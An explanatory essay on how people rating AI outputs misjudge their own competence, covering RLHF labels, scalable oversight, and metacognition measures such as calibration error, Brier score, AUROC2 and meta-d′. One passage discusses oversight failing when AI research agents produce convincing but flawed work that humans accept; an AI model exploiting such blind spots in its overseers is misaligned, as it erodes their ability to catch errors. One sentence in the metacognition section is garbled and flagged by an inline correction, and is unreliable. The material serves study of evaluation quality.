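# When evaluators of AI do not know what they cannot judge

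## Judging an output and knowing whether you can judge it

Companies that build AI systems pay people to rate the systems' outputs. An evaluator decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better, and the company uses the verdict to measure a model or to train the next one. Evaluators also make a second judgment, which they seldom write down, about whether they can tell a good answer of that kind from a bad one. This ability is called evaluative competence, and it is specific to a kind of output. A nurse may have it for questions about dosage but not for questions about tax. Evaluators who lack it may know that they do (recognised incompetence) or may believe that they have it (unrecognised incompetence). Their verdicts are equally unreliable in both cases, but they can warn others only if they know they lack the competence.

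Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a clause in the lease allows the landlord to keep the deposit. The tenant can confirm that the reply addresses the question, quotes the clause correctly, and cites a real statute. But without knowing some law, the tenant cannot check whether courts enforce such clauses or whether a later statute changed the rule. A fluent wrong answer passes every test the tenant can run, and the tenant, having found no fault, may well feel that the checking is done.

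In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people a task much like this. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, spent about twenty minutes per question researching online to check answers from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Some of the questions concerned contract law and the law of evidence. Two of the participants' comments come from cases where the model was wrong but the participant became more confident in its answer. One participant decided that a piece of hearsay was admissible and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Another found the legal question hard to understand, got nowhere with the research, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The first participant took a failure to find objections as a sign that there were none. The second knew that the question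 was out of reach and deferred to a system that is usually right, which is sensible but doesn't check the answer. Both moved their stated probability towards the wrong answer, so a researcher could not tell from that number alone which of them had noticed the difficulty. These comments were hand-picked and don't show how common either attitude is.

### Four combinations of competence and awareness

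Evaluators can be wrong in either direction about whether they are able to judge an output. Polyanskaya (2023) points out in *I know that I know* that some people do a task well, and others badly, without realising it. In the lease example, ability and belief combine to give four cases.

| | Believes "I can judge this" | Believes "I cannot judge this" |
|---|---|---|
| **Can judge it** | A property lawyer approves the answer, with good reason | A law student reads the clause correctly but calls the verdict a guess |
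| **Cannot judge it** | A tenant finds no fault and approves (unrecognised incompetence) | A tenant says that a lawyer should look at it (recognised incompetence) |

Management trainers have used a similar grid since the 1960s to describe the stages of learning a skill. For evaluators the cells are not stages, because the same person can be in different cells for two consecutive answers, and nothing on the screen shows the change.

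Because the student is too modest, a good verdict is wasted and somebody has to do the work again. The tenant who asks for a lawyer gives no verdict but correctly reports where one is missing. The other tenant gives an approval that looks exactly like the property lawyer's. When the answer is wrong, this is a false approval, which means the evaluator accepted an output they should have rejected.

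One cannot tell from a single judgment whether a person is competent. Someone who knows nothing still picks the right one of two options about half the time, and a competent lawyer sometimes makes a mistake. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table that sorts single judgments by whether they were right and whether the person felt sure. A confident, correct judgment goes in the same cell whether it came from knowledge or luck. Telling the two apart requires a series of judgments on the same kind of material.

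Some evidence suggests that people find it harder to notice what they don't know than what they do. Polyanskaya reanalysed data from 48 students who had listened to or watched long streams of syllables, sounds or abstract pictures in which certain triplets kept recurring. The students then said whether a test item was one of those triplets, and how sure they were. When the item was a real triplet, confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones. When the item had never occurred in the stream, confident answers were right less often for syllables and sounds, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy for pictures. Polyanskaya concludes that metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, fails when people have to judge what they do not know.

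That seems to me-free arithmetic to go a little too far.

*[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]*

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. People in the study felt surer when they answered "yes" than when they answered "no", and a wrong answer to a foil is always a "yes", so that habit alone explains part of the reversal. When Polyanskaya compared "yes" answers with each other and "no" answers with each other, people were again more confident in right answers about spoken syllables than in wrong ones. For environmental sounds, this was true only of the "yes" answers. The data still support the weaker claim that confidence can be less informative when it rests on something being absent. The tenant is in roughly that position, since the only reason to approve the answer is that nothing the tenant knows contradicts it.

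### From a rating to a training signal

Many ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a model on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the steps. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. Evaluators see two of its answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which produces a comparison label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The usual version assumes that a person prefers an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a two-point lead means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes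 new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher.

A comparison label contains little information. Some interfaces have evaluators rate how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers have still reduced the rating to a binary signal before training the reward model. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so an evaluator who cannot tell which answer is better must still favor one. Strength of preference would be a poor measure of confidence anyway, because an evaluator can be certain that an answer is slightly better, or suspect with little basis that it is far better. The lawyer's choice and the tenant's guess therefore enter the data in the same form.

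Human preference labels were cheap at first. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on RLHF, put 5,000 labels at roughly five hours of human labour, or under four seconds each. According to Lambert, by 2026 a human label cost a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model cost less than a cent. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers use automatic checks where an answer is verifiable, as in much of mathematics. Lambert still sees people as essential at the frontier of what models can do and for establishing which answers are true, but these are hard cases, where an evaluator's competence is least certain.

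### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do well. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2016 definition that stresses making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition that stresses systems that may outperform their supervisors. Recchia and colleagues describe the common picture as a weak but trustworthy judge who evaluates a stronger system. In debate, one proposed method, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts debate with recursive reward modelling, which hands parts of the judgment to other trained models, and with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These methods change what has to be evaluated and who or what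 evaluates it, but where a person still judges an argument or a step, that person can be wrong about being able to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory uses such protocols in production. They also expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

The contrast between the two tenants also applies to whole research programmes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. If the agents find no solution, the researchers will know that they have failed, but if the agents produce compelling work with errors that nobody detects, the researchers will wrongly believe that they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues trace the second outcome to tasks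 that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

### Three evaluators with the same record

A small example makes it possible to say exactly what an unaware evaluator is missing. Suppose an evaluator marks 100 answers as correct or incorrect. Sixty fall within the evaluator's competence, and on these 95% of the verdicts are right: 57 right, 3 wrong. The other forty fall outside it, and there the evaluator does no better than a coin, with 20 right and 20 wrong. In total 77 verdicts are right and 23 are wrong. (Real competence has no such sharp edge, and a persuasive wrong answer can push people below 50%.)

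Evaluators A, B and C all have this record and give identical verdicts. They differ only in the confidence they report, which is the probability they assign to each verdict being right.

| Evaluator | Confidence on the 60 | Confidence on the 40 | Average confidence | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| B | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 77% |

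C is overconfident, which is the familiar case. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 18 points, so anyone who relied on C's reports would expect 5 errors where there are 23.

B looks much better on calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right at that confidence. B says 77% and is right 77% of the time. But B is underconfident by 18 points on the sixty answers and overconfident by 27 points on the forty, and the two errors cancel (60 × 18 = 40 × 27). Fleming and Lau illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster whose average prediction of rain matches the share of rainy days. If it rained on 60% of days, a forecaster could achieve this by predicting a 60% chance every morning, but the forecasts wouldn't show which days were more likely to be rainy.

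The difference matters when a company has to decide which answers to check. Suppose it can afford to have a specialist, who never errs, check forty of the hundred answers. With A's reports, it sends the forty that A marked at 50%, and the specialist corrects 20 of the 23 errors. With B's or C's reports, it has no reason to pick one answer over another, and forty chosen at random will contain about nine errors on average. Because B's reports are accurate on average, the company can learn from them that there are 23 errors, which may persuade it to pay for more checking, but not which answers are wrong.

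Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. A has it and B does not. One simple index is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls discrimination. It is about 27 points for A (83% minus 56%) and zero for B and C. A still cannot say which twenty of the forty verdicts are wrong because, as Fleming and Lau explain, the correct answers of someone performing at chance are flukes. But A does know where competence ends, which is enough to send the right forty answers to the specialist.

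An evaluator can thus fail to recognize its own errors because it lacks sensitivity or because it is overconfident, and correcting the overconfidence does not improve the sensitivity. If C sees the record and lowers every report to 77%, C becomes B. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a hypothetical quiz-taker who gets 60% of the answers right and reports 90% confidence on each right answer and 80% on each wrong one. This person is overconfident by 26 points on average, but anyone who learns the pattern can pick out every error from the reports alone. No rescaling of B's reports could reveal B's errors, because B reports the same confidence for every answer.

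## How to measure whether evaluators know when they are wrong

Every measure here is calculated from how sure the evaluator was of each verdict and whether the verdict was right. The measures summarize these data differently, and an evaluator can score perfectly on one and fail another. Evaluators A, B and C are useful for comparing the measures because their verdicts are identical, so any difference between their scores comes only from their confidence.

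### The confidence–accuracy curve

The simplest approach is to sort the verdicts by stated confidence and work out, for each level, how many are right:

accuracy at level k = right verdicts at level k ÷ all verdicts at level k

Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a curve, and for a perfectly calibrated evaluator every point lies on the diagonal. A has two points on the diagonal, at 50% and 95%, and B has one, at 77%. C has a single point at 95% confidence, 18 percentage points below the diagonal.

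The curve also works with a scale of "low, medium, high", which is one reason Mickes's *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis* recommends it for eyewitnesses. Mickes contrasts it with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots how often witnesses pick the guilty suspect against how often they pick an innocent one, as they become more willing to pick somebody. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a group of witnesses can tell guilty from innocent, but not how far to trust one confident witness.

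One group of people can discriminate better than another without its confident judgments being more accurate. Mickes reanalysed an experiment by Palmer and colleagues in which people saw a stranger for either 5 or 90 seconds and then tried to find that person in a line-up. Those who looked for longer discriminated better (a partial area under the ROC curve of 0.128 against 0.098, a difference on the edge of statistical significance). High-confidence identifications were about equally accurate in both groups, though the 5-second group made fewer of them. Mickes concludes that a police chief choosing between line-up procedures should look at the ROC curve, and a juror weighing one identification should look at the confidence–accuracy curve. Similarly, a company choosing evaluators of AI outputs needs to know how well each one tells good answers from bad, but someone about to act on a single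 confident approval needs to know how often such approvals are right.

That second person should draw the curve for approvals only, because accurate rejections could otherwise hide a high rate of false approvals. That curve depends heavily on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose an evaluator confidently approves 60% of correct answers and 6% of incorrect ones. If half of all answers are correct, 91% of the confident approvals are right. If only one answer in ten is correct, the figure drops to 53%, although the evaluator's behavior hasn't changed. A curve from a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers is therefore a poor guide to work with a different mix.

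Sparse data are another problem. Mickes showed 302 students a video of a carjacking, and among those who could recall no details about the person they picked, only two made a high-confidence identification. Both were correct, but two people are too few for a reliable curve of accuracy against confidence.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how many verdicts fall at each level:

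ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of verdicts at level k and N is the total. C scores 0.18, while A and B both score zero, so ECE cannot distinguish an evaluator who knows the limits of their competence from one who gives the same answer every time.

It is also biased upward when there are few verdicts. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten judgments at 70% confidence may get six right, or nine, and the average gap from luck alone is about 11 points. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Grouping verdicts into wider bands of confidence reduces the noise, but then overconfidence and underconfidence within a band can cancel, as they do in B's single report of 77%.

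### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence f and outcome o, where o is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For A the sum is 57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² + 40 × 0.5² = 12.85, which over 100 verdicts gives 0.1285. B scores 0.1771 and C 0.2095. (An evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting their true confidence, so the Brier score can also serve as a rule for payment.)

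The score becomes much more informative when split into parts, using a formula that Fleming and Lau take from research on probability forecasts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (accuracyₖ − overall accuracy)²

uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero. Resolution is high when verdicts at different confidence levels differ in accuracy. A wide spread of confidence isn't enough, because an evaluator who picks between 50% and 95% confidence by tossing a coin has no resolution in the long run.

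| Evaluator | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0486 | 0.1771 | 0.1285 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.1771 |
| C | 0.0324 | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.2095 |

Uncertainty is the same for all three because it depends only on how many verdicts are right. B's score equals it exactly, so B's reports give no information beyond the average. C's extra loss of 0.0324, which is 0.18 squared, comes entirely from miscalibration. C could remove it by reporting 77% every time, but would then only match B's score. A's advantage over B comes entirely from resolution.

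People can change on one of these dimensions with little change on the other. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an accurate classifier's predictions, then worked without them. In the group that had seen cautious probabilities, the reliability term fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Resolution rose by 0.010, but not credibly more than in the other groups. These participants mostly learned to be less extreme, which is roughly C's move towards B.

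The total Brier score is a poor way to compare evaluators who differ in accuracy. Someone who gets 95% of an easy batch right, and says 95% every time, scores 0.0475. That is far better than A's score, yet this person's confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Resolution alone does not show whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If A swapped the two reports, claiming 95% on the coin-toss answers and 50% on the others, resolution would still be 0.0486, but the reliability term would rise to 0.2025.

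### The area under the type-2 ROC curve

Psychologists call the judgment itself the type-1 task and the rating of one's own judgment the type-2 task. A type-2 ROC curve shows how well confidence sorts right verdicts from wrong ones. To draw it, choose a cut-off, count every report at or above it as "sure", and compute two rates:

type-2 hit rate = right verdicts with "sure" ÷ all right verdicts

type-2 false-alarm rate = wrong verdicts with "sure" ÷ all wrong verdicts

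Each cut-off gives one point, and the curve joins them. A was sure of 57 of the 77 right verdicts (74%) and 3 of the 23 wrong ones (13%). The area under the curve, or AUROC2, has a simple meaning:

AUROC2 = P(a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one) + ½ P(they have equal confidence)

for a right and a wrong verdict picked at random. A scores 0.80, while B and C score 0.50, which is chance.

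AUROC2 uses only the order of the confidence reports. The overconfident quiz-taker would score a perfect 1 if he reported lower confidence in every wrong answer than in any right one. Fleming and Lau regard this insensitivity to the overall level of confidence as an advantage over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, which change when a modest person rates everything low. But because AUROC2 does not detect overconfidence, it must be used with a measure of calibration.

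The more serious problem is that AUROC2 depends on how many of the answers are outside the evaluator's competence. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers in A's next batch are outside its competence, and A again marks exactly those at 50%. A has separated the answers it can judge from those it can't as well as before, but AUROC2 falls to 0.65 because most of its right verdicts are now lucky guesses.

A better score can also come from better performance rather than better monitoring. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) asked 33 language models to answer multiple-choice exam questions and state their confidence. AUROC2 rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between two of Google's Gemma models, and from 0.71 to 0.80 between Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The newer Gemma model correctly answered 83% of the questions that its predecessor had got wrong with confidence of at least 70, and was nearly as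 confident as its predecessor on the rest. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the same kind of errors by Opus 4.1, but its confidence on the rest was about eight points lower, so only Opus had become better at monitoring its mistakes.

Cacioli's data also show that AUROC2 can be unreliable. When Cacioli divided the questions into six subject areas, a typical model had only 20 errors per area, and over a third of the 95% intervals were wider than 0.25. For one model, software had filled in 980 missing confidence reports with 50. The paper's first version reported an AUROC2 of 0.53 for that model, but the value was 0.80 on the 518 genuine reports alone.

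### Meta-d′ and the ratio

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) presents meta-d′, a measure meant to separate monitoring from performance. Meta-d′ is how good at the task an ideally self-aware person would have to be to produce the same confidence pattern as a real person.

The measurement relies on a model from signal detection theory, in which each output gives the evaluator an impression of how correct it is. Correct outputs make a better impression on average than incorrect ones, but impressions vary within each group, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The evaluator approves every output whose impression exceeds a threshold c. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations.

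**Estimate d′ from the verdicts.** Let H be the share of correct outputs that the evaluator approves and F the share of incorrect outputs that the evaluator approves, which is the rate of false approvals. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An evaluator who approves 84% of correct outputs and 16% of incorrect ones has a d′ of about 2. A more lenient colleague who approves 93% and 31% has the same d′ with a lower threshold, so leniency does not pass for skill.

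**Work out the ideal confidence pattern.** An ideal observer bases confidence on the same impression, and is sure when it lies far from c. For approvals, this means a second threshold c₂, higher than c. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, derive the two rates from the areas under the bell curves:

type-2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(c₂ − d′/2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

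type-2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(c₂ + d′/2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Rejections mirror approvals. With d′ = 2, c = 0 and confidence thresholds one unit either side of c, the ideal observer is confident in 59% of its right verdicts and 14% of its wrong ones. Moving the thresholds traces out the type-2 curves for approvals and rejections. The shapes of these curves depend only on d′ and c.

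**Meta-d′ comes from running the calculation backwards.** Suppose an evaluator with a d′ of 2 is sure of 59% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ that was sure of 59% of its right verdicts would be sure of fewer than 30% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce both percentages with a d′ of about 1.2, so the evaluator's meta-d′ is about 1.2. With several confidence levels, software searches for the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make the observed counts most probable.

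In this example, dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives 1.2/2, or 0.6. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, and interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating. A study's conclusion can depend on whether it measures sensitivity or efficiency. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), sensitivity rose with performance on a reasoning test, but efficiency did not.

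The method fits approvals and rejections separately. An evaluator may need little evidence to approve with confidence but a great deal to reject with confidence. In a worked example by Maniscalco and Lau, such uneven thresholds lower the overall type-2 hit rate from 59% to 54%, with d′ and the false-alarm rate unchanged. Under meta-d′, this drop counts as a difference in where people put their thresholds, not as weaker monitoring. Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether that is right, but the drop is still a loss for anyone who has to use the reports.

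A larger problem appears when the ratio is calculated for evaluator A. If A's errors are spread evenly over correct and incorrect outputs, its d′ is about 1.5 and its meta-d′ about 2.75, a ratio of nearly 1.9, so A seems to monitor almost twice as well as an ideal observer. This happens because the model assumes one level of difficulty, while A's hundred answers mix two. A's confidence differs only between the group of sixty answers and the group of forty, not within either group. Laboratory researchers treat such mixing as contamination and try to keep difficulty constant. But a company that uses evaluators wants them to recognize which answers they cannot judge, and a test at a single difficulty would not measure that ability. A ratio from realistic work of mixed difficulty should therefore not be compared with the ideal value of 1.

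### How well the ratio holds up

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets, all from simple perceptual tasks such as deciding whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. As one check, Rahnev lowered the confidence ratings on a few right answers and raised them on a few wrong ones. Every measure fell, as it should. Altering 2% of the trials this way in one dataset cut average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

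Rahnev then compared easier and harder versions of the same task. Measures that make no correction for performance, including AUROC2 and meta-d′ itself, rose by between 1.3 and 3 standard deviations as the task got easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of this and left a slight fall of about 0.2. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrected, leaving a fall of about 0.6. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, used a public database of confidence studies with 6,912 participants and also found that the difference declined clearly as performance rose, while the ratio declined less. Guggenmos concluded that no current measure is fully independent of performance, but noted that some of the link could be real, since people who are good at a task may also be better or worse at monitoring it.

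Metacognitive bias also affects the ratio slightly. When Rahnev recoded the same ratings to make people look more confident, the ratio rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An evaluator could therefore raise their ratio a little by favouring the top of the confidence scale. Another measure, meta-noise, estimates how much random error enters the confidence rating. It moved slightly the other way, so Rahnev suggests checking important results with both measures.

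Low performance causes worse problems, because d′ approaches zero as accuracy approaches chance, and dividing by it produces extreme values. Rahnev recommends tasks on which people get more than about 69% right, and Guggenmos recommends about 80%. In Guggenmos's simulations, ratios from 250 trials at 60% accuracy correlated at only 0.2 between sessions. With 400 to 600 trials, the correlation was about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and 0.8 at 80%. Evaluators judging work beyond their ability are near the bottom of that accuracy range, so the ratio is least reliable for the people one would most like to test.

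Rahnev also left out participants with accuracy below 60% and those who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials. This makes sense for comparing measures, but it would have excluded both B and C.

Researchers partly disagree about how many judgments a test needs. Guggenmos split each person's real data in half and found that the ratios from the two halves correlated at 0.6 or less when each half had fewer than 400 trials. Guggenmos therefore recommended at least 400. Rahnev objects that many of the studies behind that figure mix conditions. Using large datasets and one condition at a time, Rahnev found correlations above 0.8 with 100 trials, but only about 0.4 with 50. Both calculations compare halves of the same data, so neither shows whether a person's score stays stable over time.

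Rahnev had one dataset suitable for measuring agreement between days, with 70 people tested on six days. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement for the ratio was 0.42 with 400 trials and 0.16 with 50. For average confidence, it was above 0.86 however many trials Rahnev used. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a similar value, 0.86, for 120 volunteers who played a 40-trial game 15 times over eight weeks. So it seems fairly easy to measure how confident a person tends to be, but hard to get a stable measure of how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. One dataset is weak evidence for the second conclusion, but a smaller study that Rahnev cites also found low values.

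*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) helps somewhat with short tests. The usual method fits each person separately and then averages the results, giving every estimate equal weight. Fleming's hierarchical method fits everyone at once, so people with noisy data have less influence on the group estimate. In simulations of 20 people with fewer than about 200 trials each, the usual method often detected departures from ideal monitoring that did not exist. The hierarchical method kept these false alarms under control down to about 50 trials each. It suits questions about groups, such as whether nurses monitor themselves better than students. It is less useful for deciding whether to rely on one particular nurse, because it pulls that nurse's estimate towards the group's. Guggenmos also found that hierarchical ratios depended more on performance than ordinary ones did.

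Collecting this many judgments takes a long time when people evaluate real AI outputs. Deciding between Xs and Os takes seconds, but Recchia and colleagues' participants needed twenty minutes per question. At that rate, 100 judgments take 33 hours and 400 take 133. For most evaluators, a rough confidence–accuracy curve is probably the most that anyone will have time to measure.

### Where the right answers come from

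All these measures also require knowing which verdicts were right. In a perception experiment, the researcher knows this because they made the pictures. Companies need evaluators largely because they can't check every answer so easily.

One partial solution is to mix test items into the evaluator's queue without marking them. Specialists have already established whether these outputs are correct, so the company can compare the evaluator's verdicts and confidence with the known answers. But because someone must be able to establish those answers, test items are likely to come from the easier part of the work.

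The running example shows how misleading that can be. Suppose every test item resembles the sixty answers that the evaluators are competent to judge. A and C both report 95% confidence on these and are right 95% of the time, so their results are identical and perfectly calibrated. B is also right 95% of the time but reports 77%, so B looks underconfident by 18 points and has the worst Brier score (0.080, against 0.048 for the other two). The company would prefer C to B and could not tell C from A, because C is overconfident only on the forty answers that the test left out.

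Mistakes that specialists plant in test items, such as a wrong date or a missing "not", may be easier to spot than a language model's own. Real model errors that specialists have caught are better test material, but they exclude the errors that specialists miss. If the share of bad answers in the test differs from the share in the real work, the accuracy of confident approvals will differ too, as in the example with one good answer in ten.

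Delayed expert review uses real outputs instead. The evaluator records a verdict and a confidence level, and later a specialist judges a sample of the same outputs without seeing the evaluator's answers. Sometimes an event shows whether the verdict was right, as when a court rules on a clause or a program crashes.

The sample has to be random, or at least deliberately include confident verdicts. A company that wants to correct errors will naturally send its specialists the low-confidence cases, but if it reviews only those, it will never discover an evaluator like C, who has none. A small random sample is enough to detect gross overconfidence, although a usable estimate of meta-d′/d′ takes hundreds of judgments. Twenty of C's verdicts would contain between four and five errors on average, whereas C's reports imply one, and there is less than a 4% chance that they would contain one or none.

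Specialists make mistakes too. If the reviewer is wrong on a random 10% of cases, an evaluator who is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time, and an accurate report of 95% confidence will look overconfident. If the reviewer and the evaluator tend to make the same mistakes, the evaluator will instead look better than they are. When the question is whether an answer is good rather than correct, there may be no fact for the reviewer to establish. Katyal and Fleming (2024) warn in *The future of metacognition research* that their field's precise methods may have led it to neglect judgments without an obvious right answer, such as people's assessments of their own emotional states.

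Even a good test covers only the work that somebody can check. Applying its result to the rest assumes that knowing one's limits is a fairly general ability, which Rahnev describes as hotly debated. According to *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, earlier studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Measures that do not correct for performance can make this ability seem general just because the same people do well on both tasks.

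Cacioli's results for language models are a direct, if distant, warning that AUROC2 may not carry over from one test or subject to another. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROC2 on that test did not predict their AUROC2 on the exam questions (the rank correlation was 0.00). The two tests differed both in their questions and in how they asked about confidence, so either difference could be responsible. Within the exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied and professional subjects but 0.49, no better than chance, on natural science. Cacioli cautions that most of these single-model profiles are unreliable, though the intervals for these two subjects did not overlap. The model's overall score of 0.71 did not reveal that its confidence failed to separate right answers from wrong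 ones on science questions.

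## What makes people feel able to judge

Evaluator C reports 95% confidence in verdicts that are no better than chance. The measures in the last section show how far off that confidence is, but not how a person arrives at it. One old idea is that people inspect their memory directly, so someone trying to recall the capital of Peru would check whether the memory is there and report how strong it seems. Most researchers now think that people infer their confidence from cues, which are signs that tend to accompany correct answers but can also accompany wrong ones.

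### The cues

The best-known cue is how easily an answer comes to mind. People are more confident in answers they reach quickly, which usually serves them well because right answers tend to come faster. But an experimenter can produce this speed artificially. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, describes an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which people who saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions beforehand later recalled those answers faster and with more confidence. Familiarity has a similar effect, since people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before.

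Supporting reasons also affect confidence, partly through how easily they come to mind. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, reports that people who had to list four reasons for an answer were less confident in it than people who had to list one. Four reasons are normally better evidence than one, but the third and fourth are harder to find, and that difficulty apparently lowered confidence more than the extra reasons raised it.

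People also make little use of what they know about their own minds. When students predicted how many word pairs they would remember, their predictions were about the same whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year, although they presumably knew that people forget. The tenant from the lease example may likewise know that tenancy law is full of exceptions but give that little weight when a reply is easy to follow.

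### Koriat's self-consistency model

Koriat's own theory began with a 1975 experiment in which people saw pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, and guessed which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". They got 58% right, somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some sounds suit some meanings. Oddly, they could also tell their better guesses from their worse ones without knowing the languages. Accuracy rose from 54% for "a totally wild guess" to 66% at the highest level of confidence.

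A second experiment included many pairs on which most people choose the wrong translation. On those pairs, people were more confident when they answered wrongly. In both experiments, people were more confident when they chose the popular answer, which in the first experiment was usually right.

Koriat explains this by supposing that a person facing two options samples a handful of thoughts about them, perhaps seven. A thought here can be an argument, a half-memory or just an association. Each one favours one option, the person picks the option with more support, and confidence depends on how well the thoughts agree. If p is the share of them that supports the chosen answer, Koriat measures agreement as

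self-consistency = 1 − √(p(1 − p))

which is 0.51 when four thoughts out of seven agree, 0.65 when six do, and 1 when all seven do. The formula takes no account of whether the thoughts are any good. Koriat also assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of thoughts, and this is why confidence goes with popularity.

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells tenants that the landlord may keep the deposit, and 70% of the thoughts a lay reader might have favour this reply (the clause is in writing, the tenant signed it, the statute exists). If each reader samples seven thoughts, 87% of readers will accept the wrong answer, with an average of 5.2 thoughts supporting it. The other 13% will reject it, with an average of 4.3 thoughts supporting the rejection. Readers who are wrong will therefore feel surer than those who are right, although everyone has followed the same procedure.

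In the 2008 study, 41 students answered 105 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat sorted the questions by the answer most students gave. The last column shows how closely each student's confidence correlated with being right, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Questions on which | Number | Answers right | Average confidence | Confidence–accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
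| Most students were right | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| There was no clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Most students were wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

(The article reverses the two percentages in the first row, but its overall averages fit only the order shown here.) On the 13 misleading questions, the few students who answered correctly were less confident than the many who answered incorrectly. Speed also misled the students, because wrong answers came faster than right ones. The better-informed half of the group showed the same pattern as the rest.

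If confidence tracks agreement, it should predict other people's answers better than it predicts the truth. Koriat tested this on 36 of the questions. Average confidence was 12.4 points higher than the share of right answers, but only 6.8 points higher than the share of other students who gave the same answer. Koriat (2024) later restated the general claim that confidence tracks how reliable a choice is and reflects its accuracy only indirectly.

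Koriat looked for misleading questions on purpose, so the study does not show how often people share an error in ordinary life. Nor does it establish that people consult a feeling of agreement. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose a rival theory in which people weigh facts (a city with a famous football team is probably large), and Koriat grants that it predicts the same reversal on misleading questions. Under both theories, an error that comes naturally to most people will also feel right to them, so it makes little difference to someone relying on evaluators which theory is right.

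### The illusion of explanatory depth and overclaiming

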